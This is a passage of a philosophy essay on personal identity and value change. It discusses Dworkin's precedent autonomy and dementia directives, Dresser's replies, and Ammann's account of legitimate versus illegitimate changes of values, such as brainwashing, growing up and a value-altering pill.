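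In *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, Dworkin (1986) had already argued that such instructions are binding. He considers two explanations of why we let people make their own decisions. On the *evidentiary view*, we do so because people usually know best what is good for them. This view gives us little reason to follow a directive, since its author had never experienced dementia. But we also respect choices that people know to be bad for them. We let a man smoke even if he wishes he didn't, and we let a patient refuse treatment so that somebody else can have it.

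Dworkin therefore prefers the *integrity view*, on which autonomy matters because it lets people shape their lives according to their own convictions. Someone with serious dementia can no longer do this. She still has a right to have others act in her best interests, but not a right to decide against those interests. Her earlier decision has authority because it was about what her life as a whole should be like. Dworkin calls this *precedent autonomy*.

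He tests the idea on a Jehovah's Witness who signs a document refusing any blood transfusion, even if he later asks for one. The last row of the table covers a different patient, who signed a directive refusing life-prolonging treatment if he developed dementia.

| The patient's condition when he pleads for treatment | What respect for his autonomy requires, according to Dworkin |
|---|---|
| Of sound mind | Treat him |
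| Of sound mind, but sure to be appalled tomorrow | Treat him |
| Deranged by an accident, and sure to be appalled when he recovers | Follow the document |
| Permanently demented | Follow the document |

The patients in the second and third rows would both regret the transfusion, so their regret can't explain why Dworkin treats them differently. The difference is that the man of sound mind, unlike the deranged man, still has the authority to change his mind. Dworkin admits that his verdict in the last row is "austere", since it means letting a man die while he begs to live. He allows that we might have other good reasons to treat the man, but says that doing so would violate the man's autonomy.

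Precedent autonomy also requires that the patient actually made a decision anticipating his present situation. Relatives can't appeal to it by saying that he was an active man who would have hated to live like this. What he would probably have wanted is at most evidence about his best interests.

On this account, people don't lose authority just because their values change. If the Jehovah's Witness lost his faith while of sound mind, he could tear up the document, and the middle-aged Russian could change his mind about his land. Dworkin suggests that someone may have lost the capacity for autonomy if his choices are "radically discontinuous" with the values of his earlier life, but he says only "perhaps". He needs that qualification because, as a general test, discontinuity would let families overrule every convert.

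Dworkin also acknowledges that his argument assumes the patient is the same person who signed the directive. If dementia ended one person and began another, Margo's directive would be one woman's instruction to let a different woman die. Dworkin thinks identity survives even the most serious dementia, but accepts that he would have to abandon many of his conclusions if it didn't. Anyone who claims control over an altered successor on the grounds that "that won't be me" therefore gives up the best reason for letting them decide what happens to that person's body.

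The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser gives priority to the patient as she is now. In *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), she argues that doctors should sometimes disregard a directive that would hasten death if the patient can still enjoy and take part in her life. Part of her case is that people who write directives don't know what their later lives will be like. In *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives* (2018), she cites research showing that people overestimate how badly illness and injury will affect their well-being, and adds that patients with dementia often adapt to a life they would once have dreaded. *Personhood, Critical Interests, and the Moral Imperative of Advance Directives* replies that people make decisions all the time without knowing how they will turn out, so it would be paternalistic to set Margo's directive aside for that reason.

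Dresser's point about ignorance is strong against someone who signed a directive because she expected to be miserable, but much weaker against Margo, who objected that a life without self-awareness wasn't worth having, however pleasant. A nurse who had looked after cheerful patients with dementia for twenty years could sign the same directive for the same reason, and she would not be ignorant of what such a life is like.

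Dresser needs her moral argument to overrule the nurse. She says that patients often forget the values behind their directives and acquire other concerns, and that ending the life of someone who isn't suffering conflicts with our duties to vulnerable people. Dworkin would agree that Margo has an interest in her present pleasures, but he thinks she also has an interest in how her life goes as a whole. One could also argue on Dresser's side that Margo's present wishes are authentic in the sense that she isn't alienated from them. But that may be only because she can no longer ask whether she endorses them.

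Unlike identity, which is all or nothing, authority can be divided, so the earlier Margo might have the final say on some matters and not on others. One of Dworkin's examples is a directive that the patient's property go to charity instead of being spent on her care. As long as someone else provides good care, Margo would not notice the loss, and his argument seems strong enough to support the gift. It is much harder to believe that convictions she no longer understands could justify withholding antibiotics, which would end her life.

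### How the change came about

Margo's illness changed her without her consent, whereas Aneri would join the police knowing that the job might change her. Ammann thinks this kind of difference matters morally, whatever the new values are. In one of Ammann's examples, a man finds jazz boring but suspects that he is missing something, so he listens attentively for weeks until he loves it. This is aspiration in Callard's sense. In another example, Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Both come to love jazz, which is harmless, so if we object to what happened to Elsa, we must be objecting to the process.

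Ammann calls the man's change *legitimate* and Elsa's *illegitimate*, terms borrowed from political philosophy, where they can describe institutions' procedures. A change is more legitimate the more the person directs it and the more able they remain to slow, stop or redirect it. Finley, for instance, comes to love jazz after a recommendation system keeps offering videos about it. Nobody forces Finley to watch, but the company designed the system to make money, and such systems can be hard to stop using. Ammann finds this case neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate, and doesn't claim that self-direction is all that matters.

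Other tests are possible. We might ask whether the person approved of the change beforehand, whether she approves of it afterwards, or whether it was gradual. We can try each of them on three cases:

- A cult brainwashes a recruit over two years, until she is devoted to it.
- A small boy wants to drive trains when he grows up, but by 18 he wants to study Greek literature. (The philosopher R. M. Hare gives this as an example from his own life.)
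- Someone slips a pill into a woman's coffee. Overnight she stops caring about her friends, and the pill also makes her glad that she took it.

| Test | Brainwashing | Growing up | The pill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval beforehand | Fails | Often fails | Fails |
| Approval afterwards | Passes | Usually passes | Passes |
| Gradualness | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Ammann's self-direction | Fails | Partly passes | Fails |

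Most people would want a test that growing up passes and the other two cases fail. If the test were the earlier self's approval, growing up would fail, because the boy would have been dismayed to hear about the Greek. Children could block most of the changes in values that come with becoming an adult.

Gradualness has some appeal because a slow change preserves Parfit's psychological continuity and gives people time to object. But a slow change is also harder to notice. A cult that demanded total commitment on the first evening would frighten most recruits away, so it has reason to increase its demands over two years. A slow-release version of the pill would also pass the test, though it would be no better for the woman's friends.

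Approval afterwards is the worst test, because all three cases pass it. The pill would make the woman glad of the change whether it was good or terrible, so we can't learn from her gladness which it was. An adult's approval of how he grew up is better evidence, because adults sometimes look back and disapprove.

Later approval can mislead people even when nobody has manipulated them. Pettigrew discusses Deborah, who has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty, but a child conceived three months later would not face this risk. She expects that if she conceives now, she will love that particular child and be glad she didn't wait. Pettigrew agrees with most people that she should wait. He argues that if she reasons "I'll be glad I did it", she compares the two outcomes using only the values that one of them would give her. In his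 view, she should consider how much she would value each outcome if it were the one she got, and how much she values each now.

Later disapproval also doesn't show that someone should have stayed as she was. In an example of Pettigrew's, Cheragh is deciding whether to write a novel, and she will later disapprove of either choice. Writing it would raise her literary standards so much that she would wish she hadn't bothered. If she doesn't write it, she will keep her present standards, by which it would have been a great novel, and wish that she had.

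Ammann's test gives the right answer for the recruit and the woman with the pill, but growing up is a harder case for it. Children don't choose to become adults and can't stop the process, and parents and schools shape their values long before they can object. Ammann names parenting and education as areas in which the account still needs testing.

It also has trouble with changes that a person chooses but can't stop. Suppose a woman who has longed for religious faith all her life reads exactly what a pill will do and swallows it. She directed the change, but she can't halt it. A reader of Ammann's essay similarly compared some changes to crossing a hanging bridge on which it is dangerous to stop halfway. Ammann acknowledges the point but would rather miss some good changes than allow dangerous ones, and would even refuse to press a button that turned everyone in the world against war. This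 caution seems right for the button, which would change billions of people who hadn't agreed to it, but it is less convincing for the woman, who is deciding only for herself. Ulysses also gave up the power to change course when he had himself tied to the mast, and nobody thinks this made the voyage less his own.

A better test for these cases is whether the process leaves people able to judge it by standards that it didn't install. Growing up usually does, because children gain the ability to question what their parents taught them. Brainwashing undermines that ability, and the pill replaces the woman's judgment of the change with one that the pill produces. The woman who longed for faith used her own standards before she took the pill. But this test is also a matter of degree, since both strict religious upbringings and liberal ones can install many of the standards by which people later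 judge them.

An illegitimate change can still produce a legitimate successor. A recruit brainwashed by a cult will still feel her own future pain, and she should receive any compensation the cult pays. Her authority to make decisions is more doubtful. If she signs her house over to the cult in her second year, her family could reasonably treat the signature like one obtained at gunpoint. But if she then lives for ten years with her own money, friends outside the cult and the freedom to leave, she may still believe. If her family still refused to accept her decisions then, they would be holding the origin of her convictions against her, even though few people choose the origin of their own.
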